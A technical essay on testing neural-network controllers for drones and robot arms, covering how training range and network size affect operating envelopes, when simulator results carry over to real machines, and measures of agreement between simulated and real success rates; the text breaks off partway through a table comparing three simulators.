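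The student flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight path lasting 5.5 seconds, the typical position error was 0.17 to 0.29 metres, depending on the drone. On a small drone called the Crazyflie, the error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a network trained only for that drone, so covering many drones increased the error only modestly on this test. The student also flew with mixed two- and three-bladed propellers, although every training drone had four identical propellers.

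The hardest test of the thrust range was in a second simulator, Flightmare, where the default quadrotor has a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12. The student stayed in control and followed fast paths, but with a large height error. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the simulated drone's ratio to 5, the upper end of the training range, tracking became excellent. Since nothing else changed, the height error probably came from exceeding the training range.

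Some of the real drones slowly bobbed up and down. Their velocity measurements came from an external motion-capture system and probably arrived late. Delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation produced the same bobbing on various types of drones. The student appears to depend on changes in velocity to estimate the drone's thrust, since a linear formula could predict the thrust-to-weight ratio from its hidden state with an R² of 0.949. A memory that helps a controller adapt to new drones can therefore also make it sensitive to delay.

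### Liquid networks and their training data

Liquid neural networks are recurrent networks whose neurons respond at rates that depend on their inputs. A liquid time-constant network (LTC) computes its neurons' states by solving differential equations numerically. A closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces the numerical solver with a faster explicit formula. Both can take the time between observations as an input, unlike the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design that treats every step as equally long.

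In the 2023 study *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained networks on human demonstrations of flying a drone to a target, then tested them in surroundings that differed drastically from those in training. According to MIT's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, the tests included forests, cities, and images with added noise, rotation or blocked views, and the liquid networks outperformed many alternatives. The tests varied the camera's view, so they measured how well the networks handled different scenery rather than changes in the drone's mass or thrust.

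A follow-up shows how much such results can depend on the training data. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained drones to fly to a coloured ball and then turn left if it was red or right if blue. They trained one 34-neuron liquid network on images taken three times per second, another on images taken nine times per second and a third on irregularly spaced images. They also trained an LSTM, about 25 times as large, on the three-per-second images. In the simulated tests, every network received three images per second.

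In a simple simulator, each network ran from ten starting layouts, with a chain of 100 targets to complete each time. The liquid network trained on three images per second averaged 83.4 targets, the one trained on irregularly spaced images 56.1, the one trained on nine images per second 2.3, and the LSTM 1.4. Changing only the spacing of the training images made almost as much difference to a liquid network as replacing it with the LSTM.

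In a more realistic simulator, the gap between architectures was much smaller. With identical training data, the liquid network reached the first target and turned correctly in 79 of 100 runs, and the LSTM did so in 72. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so it may be due to chance. Training on irregularly timed data raised the liquid network's result to 96. Quach and colleagues couldn't train the LSTM on this data because it treats the time between inputs as constant, so the ability to use such data is an advantage of the liquid design. A small liquid network trained on badly matched data did worse than the LSTM, at 64.

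### Recurrent networks inside a planner

In *LiquidMPPI*, Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan (2026) compared four recurrent architectures at three sizes. Their controller consists of a network that predicts how a drone will move and a planner that uses the predictions to choose commands. At each update, the planner generates thousands of command sequences, predicts the result of each over ten steps, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. It applies the first command and then plans again from the new measurement.

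The architectures were LTC, CfC, LSTM and a neural ordinary differential equation (NODE), which computes its hidden state by solving a learned equation. Each came in three sizes, with a hidden state of 8, 32 or 64 numbers. The smallest networks began with 2,000 training samples, while the larger ones began with 20,000 and later collected more data from a wider set of paths. Nazarians and colleagues therefore point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

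Controllers with hidden states of the same size can have different numbers of parameters. The NODE's equation has a single layer with 18 inputs, eight from the hidden state and ten from the measurements and commands. That layer has 8 × 18 weights and 8 offsets, or 152 parameters. A standard LSTM with the same inputs and hidden state size has four such sets, or 608 parameters. Comparing the two at equal parameter counts might give a different ranking.

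All the training data came from a simplified mathematical model of the Crazyflie. In a simulator built on that model, every network completed all the ordinary paths. Nazarians and colleagues then tested the networks in CrazySim, a second simulator that combines different physics with the drone's own software. The table shows how many of 100 flights failed there on a demanding wave-shaped path.

| Predictor | Hidden state of 8 | Hidden state of 32 | Hidden state of 64 |
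|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99 | 0 | 5 |
| NODE | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CfC | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LTC | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The LSTM's failures almost disappeared at 32, but those networks also had at least ten times the data. No architecture improved from 32 to 64 with the same amount of initial data.

On five ordinary paths in CrazySim, with planner settings different from those used on the harder path, the CfC network completed all 500 flights at every size. The NODE network of size 64 completed only 20 of 500, although the same design had failed once in 100 flights on the harder path. A map for one of these predictors therefore applies only with the planner settings used to make it. Each CrazySim result comes from one selected training run per design, so differences between architectures may partly come from the training runs.

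More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better tracking. The LSTM with a hidden state of 64 predicted ordinary paths most accurately, but it had the highest average tracking cost of the four models in the simplified simulator. Nazarians and colleagues also tested the models beyond their training range in one respect, by raising the limit on commanded tilt from 15 degrees to 50. With a hidden state of 8, the LSTM's prediction error grew sharply, while the liquid networks' errors stayed fairly low. With a hidden state of 64, all four models had similar errors. This test measured predictions without the planner, so it doesn't show how far a drone using each model could tilt and still recover.

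On a real Crazyflie, the CfC network with a hidden state of 8 completed all five ordinary paths, while the LSTM completed only one. Both completed the wave-shaped path, with an error of 0.207 metres for the CfC and 0.256 metres for the LSTM. Nazarians and colleagues present these flights as demonstrations rather than evidence of reliability. The planner that used the original mathematical model instead of a network had the lowest error on the wave-shaped path in CrazySim and completed every flight.

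### Width and depth in reinforcement learning

Network sizes can be compared more cleanly when the networks share a training method. Bauersfeld and colleagues trained networks to race a drone within a thrust limit that the user can adjust. They varied the limit from 1.6 to 4.5 times the drone's weight and compared lap times with those of specialist networks, each trained for a single limit.

| Neurons per layer | Average slowdown | Slowdown at the worst limit |
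|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.14% | 13.26% |
| 128 | 2.09% | 4.97% |
| 256 | 2.22% | 3.20% |
| 512 | 3.87% | 4.76% |

The narrowest network did worst, and the widest did worse than the middle two. Bauersfeld and colleagues suggest that large networks are harder to train by reinforcement learning. Every size had the same number of training steps, so a longer run might have helped the widest one. The best choice depends on the criterion, since 128 neurons gave the best average and 256 gave the best worst case.

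The two network architectures differed more clearly in the range of thrust limits they could handle than in average lap time. A simple network that received the thrust limit as an extra input was 2.63 percent slower than the specialists on average. A FiLM network, which uses the limit to rescale and shift the signals between layers, was 2.80 percent slower. At the lowest limit, the simple network crashed, while the FiLM network completed the track.

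Much deeper networks helped simulated robots learn to reach goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks and went up to 1,024 layers on some of the hardest. The main score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near the goal. Compared with the usual four layers, deeper networks improved this score by 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 times on humanoid tasks. Improvement often came in jumps. For example, a humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked there.

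Most of these results are task scores in the conditions used for training, but one experiment tested controllers beyond those conditions. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then gave it goals further away. With 4 layers, the controller reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. At least in this maze, greater depth let the controller reach goals well beyond the training range.

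Another experiment separated the effect of a network's depth from the effect of the data it collects. One network explored while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. Depth helped the network both find good data and learn from it, so an ordinary comparison of deep and shallow networks measures the two effects together.

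The gains also depended on the learning algorithm. With more conventional methods, depth beyond four layers either brought no improvement or made the results worse. Even the main method benefited little from depth when it learned from a fixed dataset. A tester can't assume that a deeper controller will be better without knowing how it was trained.

### How much depends on the training range

The training range mattered far more than the network's size in a robot-arm task. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained simulated arms to reach a target, in some experiments with an obstacle in the way. Three layers of 256 neurons were enough for the plain reaching task when the network commanded changes in the joint angles. Larger networks brought no benefit, and two-layer networks learned more slowly. With an obstacle, a fourth layer helped slightly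 and a fifth added nothing. These comparisons measured task score and learning speed, so they don't show whether network size affects the breadth of the operating envelope.

Weihing and Eivazi tested breadth by varying the region where targets could appear. Networks trained in a 30-centimetre cube reached every target inside it, but succeeded only 4 percent of the time when targets could be anywhere within the arm's reach. Networks trained on the full region succeeded 98.9 percent of the time there and 100 percent in the small cube. They also varied the start poses. When the joints could start anywhere in their range, networks trained on a limited set of starts fell from 98.9 to 60.1 percent, while networks trained on the full set reached 95.9 percent.

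The size of the obstacles used in training had a weaker effect than Weihing and Eivazi suggest when they write that networks trained with small obstacles perform poorly against larger ones. Against an obstacle 10 centimetres in radius, networks trained on 2.5-centimetre obstacles reached the target in 84.4 percent of runs, compared with 82.6 percent for those trained on the larger size. The difference in obstacle collisions was clearer, at 6.6 percent for networks trained on the smaller size and 4.1 percent for those trained on the larger. Training with obstacles of either size mattered more than training with the right size, since networks trained without any obstacle collided in 21.3 percent of runs.

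The most consistent finding across these studies is that a network can be too small for its training method. The narrowest racing network, the two-layer arm networks and the four-layer humanoid network all did worse than larger versions trained the same way. The minimum size depends on the task and the method, since a hidden state of 16 numbers was enough for a controller that flew ten different drones. Above that minimum, extra size helped little or hurt performance for the racing drone, the arm and the planner's predictors, while Wang's robots kept improving.

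There is much less evidence that larger controllers have wider operating envelopes. Wang's maze results support this, but ranking the cart-pole controllers by their worst runs doesn't match ranking them by size, and those controllers also differed in training method. None of these studies trained controllers of several sizes on several training ranges and then mapped them all under the same conditions. A study with four sizes, three training ranges and five seeds would have 60 controllers, and running each one in the same 1,000 conditions would take about 17 hours at one rollout per second. If the larger networks had wider envelopes for every training range, size would be the likely cause.

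## Which conclusions follow from a map made in one simulator

A map shows how one controller performed in one simulator under the tested conditions. People usually want to conclude more than that, and each further conclusion needs an assumption that the existing rollouts don't establish. The table lists seven such conclusions, roughly from safest to riskiest.

| The conclusion is about | It assumes that |
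|---|---|
| Untested conditions between tested ones | Success doesn't change sharply between them |
| A different mix of the same conditions | The new mix is known, and the failure rate under each condition stays the same |
| Conditions beyond the tested range | The trend continues and the machine reaches no new limit |
| A retrained copy of the controller | Training runs differ little |
| A controller of another size | The effect of size is small or known |
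| The same controller in another simulator | The simulators agree on everything that affects this controller |
| The same controller on a real machine | The simulator includes everything that matters on the machine |

Some conclusions require several of these assumptions at once. For example, someone must make four of them to claim that next year's larger network will fly a real drone in stronger wind than anyone has simulated.

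### Between the tested conditions

Shading the area between successful tests as safe assumes something about the shape of the envelope. Krishnan and Deka (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, made such an assumption explicitly. Their controllers are short formulas with four or six adjustable numbers, called gains. They trained a neural network to predict how each of six simulated systems would move under any choice of gains, so that an optimiser could pick good gains without running the simulator every time. The network predicts better for some gains than for others, so they confined the optimiser to a "deployment region" of gains.

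Gains passed Krishnan and Deka's test if the network's predictions stayed within 15 percent of the simulated motion for 12 time steps from every start in a fixed set, and the motion stayed within operating limits. For a two-joint arm, they had to relax the threshold to 20 percent. They drew gains at random and took the convex hull of those that passed, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They then drew new gains inside the hull, took the hull of those that passed, and repeated this until the region stopped shrinking. Finally, they retrained the network on data from the region and accepted the region once at least 95 percent of 1,500 new draws passed, shrinking it further if necessary.

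A convex hull of passing gains can include gains that fail. If there is only one gain, and values from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 pass, the hull runs from 1 to 4 and includes the failing values between 2 and 3. Taking a new hull can trim the ends but can't remove this failing range, so only the 95 percent threshold limits its size. Krishnan and Deka acknowledge that they imposed convexity without establishing it, and that untested gains in the region may fail.

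The name "deployment region" is also broader than the test, which covers twelve steps, or about half a second of simulated time. A network could pass by accurately predicting the start of a fall. Krishnan and Deka point out that being in the region doesn't show that a controller stabilises the system. They checked stability separately by running the chosen controllers in simulation, where all six systems settled from the starting points they tested. They leave hardware experiments to future work.

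### A different mix of the same conditions

Testers often spread rollouts evenly over the conditions, but a machine rarely meets them evenly in use. Let f(x) be the mapped failure rate under condition x, and let q(x) describe how often each condition occurs in deployment. The share of runs with conditions in a small slice of width dx around x is q(x) dx, and a fraction f(x) of those runs fail. Adding up the slices gives

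overall failure = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx.

An overall failure rate is of little use without the mix of conditions used to calculate it, because the same map can give very different rates. Suppose a drone fails in 1 percent of flights in light wind and 20 percent in strong wind. If half the flights are in strong wind, the overall failure rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 percent. If only 5 percent are, the rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percent.

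Reweighting also makes light wind the condition where more rollouts would improve the estimate most, because 95 percent of flights take place there. With 1,000 rollouts in each kind of wind, the standard error of the failure rate is about 1.3 percentage points in strong wind and 0.3 in light wind. The reweighted rate has a standard error of about 0.3 points, nearly all of it from light wind. The estimate also depends on knowing the mix of winds. If strong wind makes up 10 percent of flights instead of 5, the failure rate rises to 2.9 percent.

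The formula can't be used for conditions that nobody mapped. Suppose 2 percent of flights take place in rain, which nobody simulated. The failure rate in rain could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall rate lies between 1.9 and 3.9 percent. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) recommends treating a lack of knowledge this way, as an interval, without assuming that any value in it is more likely than another.

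The formula also fails if f differs in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when this kind of reweighting is valid in *External Validity*. In their example, researchers want to apply the result of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects, weighting them by New York's age distribution.

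Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency, which is related to age but has no effect of its own on the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but become proficient younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older, the result may need reweighting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which researchers can't answer from statistics alone.

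Wind speed can similarly stand in for gustiness. Suppose gusts cause the drone to fail, so that it fails in 38 percent of flights in gusty strong wind and 2 percent in steady strong wind. If half the strong winds in the simulator are gusty, the map shows a 20 percent failure rate in strong wind. At a site among tall buildings where 90 percent of strong winds are gusty, the true rate is 34.4 percent, which raises the overall failure rate from 1.95 percent to about 2.7 percent. The tester would underestimate the risk even with the right mix of wind speeds. Adding gustiness to the map as a separate condition would fix this.

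Another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples concerns a variable that the treatment affects. For a walking robot, this could be how often a foot slips. A tester who knows how often a new controller falls after a slip can't weight that figure by how often the old controller slips, because the new one may slip more or less. Conditions settled before the rollout starts don't have this problem.

Krishnan and Deka's 95 percent pass rate is also an average over gains drawn uniformly from the region. Their optimiser searches for gains with a low predicted cost, so it may select gains for which the prediction is too low. The pass rate among the gains it picks could therefore be below 95 percent.

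### Beyond the tested range

A map may give no sign of a failure just outside the range it covers. In the Gym pendulum, the motor can't hold the rod more than 23.6 degrees from upright, so a rod released at rest at 30 degrees falls whatever the controller does. Yet a good controller can succeed from every resting start up to 20 degrees, and any curve fitted to those results would predict success at 30 degrees.

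Controllers sometimes work outside the range they trained on. The small network of Eschmann and colleagues flew a drone with a far higher thrust-to-weight ratio than any in its training, though less accurately. They learned this by testing it, and nobody could have inferred it from results inside the training range.

If a condition never varied, the map has no trend to extend. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses "hyperpolation" for estimating a function outside the subspace that contains the data. A map made with rotor inertia fixed at zero, as in the training simulator that D'Elia and colleagues used, is a slice through a larger space. Predicting what a real rotor would change takes knowledge from outside the map, such as the equations of motion.

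### Retrained copies and other sizes

Training the same network from a different random seed produces a different controller, and its success rate can be very different, as it was in Dash's grid worlds.

For a claim about future copies, the sample size is the number of training runs, no matter how many rollouts each copy completes. If five copies all meet a standard, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent, on the share of future copies that would miss it. Lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 59 copies, all meeting the standard. Mapping the new copy usually takes less work. Krishnan and Deka did something similar when they retested their region after retraining the network.

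Changing the network's size adds further uncertainty, especially if the training data change too. In the drone planner of Nazarians and colleagues, the smallest LSTM nearly always failed on the wave-shaped path. A map of that LSTM would not have predicted the performance of the next size up, which was trained on more data and never failed on that path.

Rankings of designs can change between tasks too, so a comparison on one task may not show which design is better for another. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, Krishnan and Deka's network had a mean prediction error of 3.57 percent, compared with 0.63 percent for an earlier design. On the cart-pole, their network's error was 3.89 percent and the earlier design's was 134.58 percent.

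### Another simulator and the real machine

Changing the simulator can change the result even if both simulators are meant to represent the same machine. Cyranka and colleagues found this when they changed only the rule for updating the pendulum's state. Agreement between two simulators is reassuring, but both may leave out the same effects. Two pendulum programs without friction or delay could agree perfectly and both be wrong about a real pendulum.

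Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two settings can differ. Applied to a drone, they are:

- how often each condition occurs, such as how often the wind is strong
- the strength of an effect, such as how much thrust a motor produces for a given command
- which effects exist at all, such as whether the sensor readings arrive late.

Reweighting by wind speed corrects only for differences in how often the wind is strong. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, f changes at every wind speed. The tester can still use the map if it includes motor strength as a condition, by reading it at the real motors' measured strength. But a map made in a simulator without delay doesn't describe a drone that has delay.

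Pearl and Bareinboim write such assumptions down in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a square marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. For the drone, reweighting is permitted if only wind is marked, but if thrust is marked, f may change. If every variable is marked, an experiment in one setting provides no information about the other. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers who list ten ways their simulator might differ from reality still haven't stated which mechanisms they assume are the same.

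Engineers approach the same problem by comparing two regions. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, defines the validation domain as the conditions where someone has compared the simulation's results with experiments, and the application domain as the conditions where people intend to use the simulation. A map's tested range is distinct from both, since a tester can run a million rollouts in winds where nobody has checked the simulator against experiments. Outside the validation domain, NAFEMS advises adding uncertainty or doing new experiments. King, Arsenlis and colleagues discuss an extreme case in nuclear energy, where the available experiments may be only distantly related to the system of interest.

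Roy and Oberkampf propose a way to calculate the added uncertainty. They measure how far the simulation is from experiment at each validated condition, fit a trend to those errors, and compute a prediction interval for the error at the new condition. Suppose engineers fly a real drone at wind speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres per second and fit a straight line to the simulator's errors. The width of the interval at speed v is proportional to

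√(1 + 1/4 + (v − 5)²/20),

which makes it about twice as wide at 14 metres per second as at 5. The extra width allows for scatter and for uncertainty about the line's slope. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the errors stop following a line, for example because the propellers behave differently in very turbulent air.

### The extrapolator's circle

An old objection to using a simulator to draw conclusions about a real machine is that the reasoning is circular. To know that the simulator is enough like the machine, we seem to need to know how the controller behaves on the machine, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the simulator. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's main examples come from biology, where researchers study animals because they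 can't do the same experiments on people.

Steel replies that researchers don't need to know the whole causal chain in the target. They can use comparative process tracing, Steel's term for comparing the model and the target at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. It helps to pick a late stage that earlier effects must pass through, since differences earlier in the chain should show up there.

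The main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and a trial on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without giving people the poison. Trott notes that some of the evidence compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so part of the difference might come from the dish.

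Khosrowi argues that this reply works better for explaining past effects than for predicting new ones. People had already been exposed to aflatoxins, so researchers could look for late stages of the process in humans. When a government considers a policy it has never tried, the late stages haven't happened yet, so researchers have nothing to compare.

Saying how a new controller will handle its first flight in strong wind is a prediction of this kind. But engineers can do experiments that economists usually can't. They can measure a motor's thrust on a test stand, time the sensor delay, and record how quickly the drone tilts after a command in calm air. The tilt measurement is especially useful because it can reveal errors in the simulated motors, propellers and delay, although two errors could cancel out. These checks provide evidence without a flight in strong wind, so I think Steel's reply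 largely succeeds for such machines. It is weakest for effects that appear only in the harshest conditions.

How closely a simulator has to resemble the machine depends on what people use it for. Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker defines a model as adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the model, its target, the users, their method and the circumstances. Parker's example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours, in a climate like today's. Success at that task wouldn't show that the model is adequate for a different climate.

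PyTorch's pendulum is accurate enough to reject a controller that drops the rod from a resting start at 5 degrees, but not to decide whether a real motor could stop a fast-moving rod, because its coarse time steps let some impossible recoveries succeed. Tests on easy starts would not reveal this error, however many of their verdicts were correct.

### What a toy task can prove

A toy task can refute a universal claim even if it doesn't resemble deployment. For example, some might claim that any network which closely copies an optimal controller will also stabilise the system. A single accurate copy that fails to do so refutes this, and Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues found several in simulation. Someone could still defend a narrower claim, such as one about walking robots only. The counterexample would no longer apply, but they would need evidence about walking robots.

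Krishnan and Deka constructed a counterexample with algebra alone. Their network describes a system's motion using internal coordinates chosen so that each coordinate's next value is a weighted sum of the current ones. The coordinates change with the gains, whereas the earlier design uses the same coordinates for all gains. To show that fixed coordinates can be strictly worse, they took a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, and two controllers. At each step, the variables change as follows:

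- under controller A, x₁ becomes ax₁ and x₂ becomes δx₂ + cx₁²
- under controller B, x₁ becomes ax₁ + γx₂² and x₂ becomes δx₂.

Under controller A, adding x₁² as a third coordinate makes the description exact, because x₁² becomes a²x₁². Under controller B, adding x₂² does the same. A fixed set of x₁, x₂ and one other coordinate can't be exact for both controllers, because the four independent functions x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₂² can't all be weighted sums of three coordinates.

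This system doesn't represent any real machine, but it proves that fixed coordinates are sometimes worse than the same number of adjustable ones. It also shows how this can happen, since each controller bends the motion differently and so needs a different extra coordinate. Toy models are often good for showing mechanisms because they leave so much out. Parker notes that modellers sometimes omit a process they know is real to learn how much it contributes.

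Krishnan and Deka tested how often the mechanism matters, which the algebra doesn't show, by training pairs of networks that differed only in whether the coordinates could change. On the cart-pole, adjustable coordinates cut the mean error from 4.68 to 3.65 percent. They helped slightly on another two-variable system and made no difference on the robot arm. On the Van der Pol oscillator, they raised the error from 7.32 to 8.06 percent.

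Even these four results don't show how often machines in general fail, because the researchers chose which systems to study. Calculating an overall failure rate with the reweighting formula requires the failure rate under each deployment condition and the frequency of each condition, and a toy task supplies neither. The wrong attractors in Dash's grid worlds give a tester of real robots a reason to look for postures in which the robot gets stuck, but the tester would have to count real robots to learn how many get stuck.

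## Checking the simulator against the real system

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same controllers in it and on the real machine. Robotics researchers usually do this to learn whether the controllers that perform better on the machine also perform better in simulation. This can be true even when nearly every simulated success rate is wrong, and it is easier to achieve than locating the edge of an envelope.

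### Paired trials and three measures of agreement

In paired trials, a tester runs the same controller in simulation and on the real system, with the same start state, objects, goal, time limit and test for success. Outcomes vary from run to run, so the tester repeats each trial and compares success rates. Each controller i has a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated success rate Sᵢ.

The Pearson correlation r measures how close these pairs of numbers lie to a straight line:

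r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²),

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line.

The Spearman correlation ρ uses only the rankings. With n controllers, no ties, and dᵢ for the difference between controller i's real and simulated rank, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the simulator ranks two controllers in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes each controller's largest violation, or zero if it has none, and averages these over the controllers. A lower MMRV is better.

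Suppose three controllers succeed in 80, 50 and 40 percent of real rollouts, and we test three simulators:

| | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine | 80% | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 30% | 35% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| Simulator 2 | 50% | 60% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Simulator 3 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

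Simulator 1 swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.7 points, or 0.067. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is 0.20. Spearman is the same for both, although a buyer who trusted simulator 2 would choose a controller that succeeds in 50 percent of rollouts over one that succeeds in 80 percent. Pearson's r is unreliable when all the controllers are about equally good in reality, because a little noise in the real trials can then change it drastically.

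Simulator 3 gets a perfect score on all three measures, but its success rates are all half the real ones. If the required success rate were 50 percent, relying on this simulator would mean wrongly rejecting A and B. The same error on a map would put the 50 percent boundary where the real success rate is 100 percent.

### Robots that slid along walls

An early paired study tested robots that navigate by camera. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 navigation contest. They ran nine controllers three times on each of five routes per arrangement, both in the real room and in simulation. The 810 runs included 405 in the real room, which took 40.5 hours.

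With the contest's settings, all but one of the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths. One cause was that Habitat let a robot that hit a wall slide along it. The controllers had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall. *Out of the Box* (2021) describes the same problem in a separate test, where real robots got stuck trying to slide.

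Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlations to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and cut the wrongly ordered pairs on the path score from nine to five out of 36.

These improved figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same real runs they used to score them. The figures are also very uncertain because they are based on only nine controllers. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97, even before accounting for how the settings were chosen. Since every real robot moves with some error, the success of the error-free setting suggests that Habitat's model of movement error was wrong, as the researchers point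 out.

### Right ranking, wrong rates

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two real robot-arm setups, and compared it with reality over about 1,500 evaluation episodes. The controllers they tested had been trained on real data, so the danger was that the simulator would look or move differently from what was in that data, not that the controllers had learned the simulator's quirks.

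The researchers matched the movement by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path. They matched the appearance by placing a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

On the task of picking up a drink can, the Pearson correlation across six controllers was 0.976 and the MMRV was 0.031. Ranking the same controllers by how accurately they reproduced recorded actions gave a correlation of 0.464 and an MMRV of 0.412.

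The drawer tasks show that a simulator can rank controllers well and still get their rates wrong. The controllers in the table are networks trained for many tasks, like the π0 model that Liao and colleagues tested.

| Controller | Opening, real | Opening, simulated | Closing, real | Closing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 60.1% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 70.4% | 46.3% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
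| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 29.6% | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| RT-2-X | 33.3% | 15.7% | 63.0% | 34.3% |
| Octo-Base | 14.8% | 0.9% | 51.9% | 44.4% |
| RT-1, start of training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% |

For opening drawers, the simulator ranks the controllers perfectly, with an MMRV of 0 and a Pearson correlation of 0.983. But it underestimates the success rates of the five controllers that ever succeeded by 14 to 24 percentage points. The average shortfall is 20 points with a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Three controllers open the drawer more than half the time in reality, but only one does in simulation.

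On closing drawers, the simulated rate is 15 points too high for RT-1-X and 29 points too low for RT-2-X, so adding 20 points to every simulated rate would not correct the errors. A simulated rate therefore needs correction from real trials of the same controller before anyone quotes it as a real rate. The real zeros in the last row are less certain than the others, because operators stopped testing that controller after two trials in case it damaged the robot.

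Changing the simulated can's weight from 10 to 80 grams, or changing the gripper's friction, moved the success rates by up to 15 percent. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misranks controllers, stayed at 0.031 every time. Someone choosing a controller can therefore ignore errors of that size, but they matter when mapping how success varies with weight or friction.

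### Comparing conditions as well as controllers

The same measures work when each point is a condition instead of a controller, which is closer to what a map requires. Li, Hsu and colleagues changed the background, lighting, surrounding objects, table texture and camera position, and recorded how much each change affected a controller's success rate. For one version of RT-1, the five changes had the same order of severity in simulation as in reality. The sizes of the effects matched less well, and a new table texture changed the success rate by 14 percentage points in simulation but 39 in reality.

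They also used the simulator to predict a weakness that nobody had tested on the real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. The researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 percent to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76 to 52 percent. The drops are similar in percentage points, but Octo-Base lost all of its successes and RT-1-X lost about a third. This is stronger evidence than a correlation on existing data, because the prediction was made before the real test and could have failed.

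### Three simulators against one robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) is the broadest comparison of simulators so far. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The models were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7, and the simulators were VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM.

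The researchers changed four things: the scene's appearance, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the object to handle, which they replaced with one the controller hadn't seen. They ranked the five controllers separately under each type of change. The first four rows of the table give the Spearman correlations with the real rankings.

| | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
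| Appearance | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
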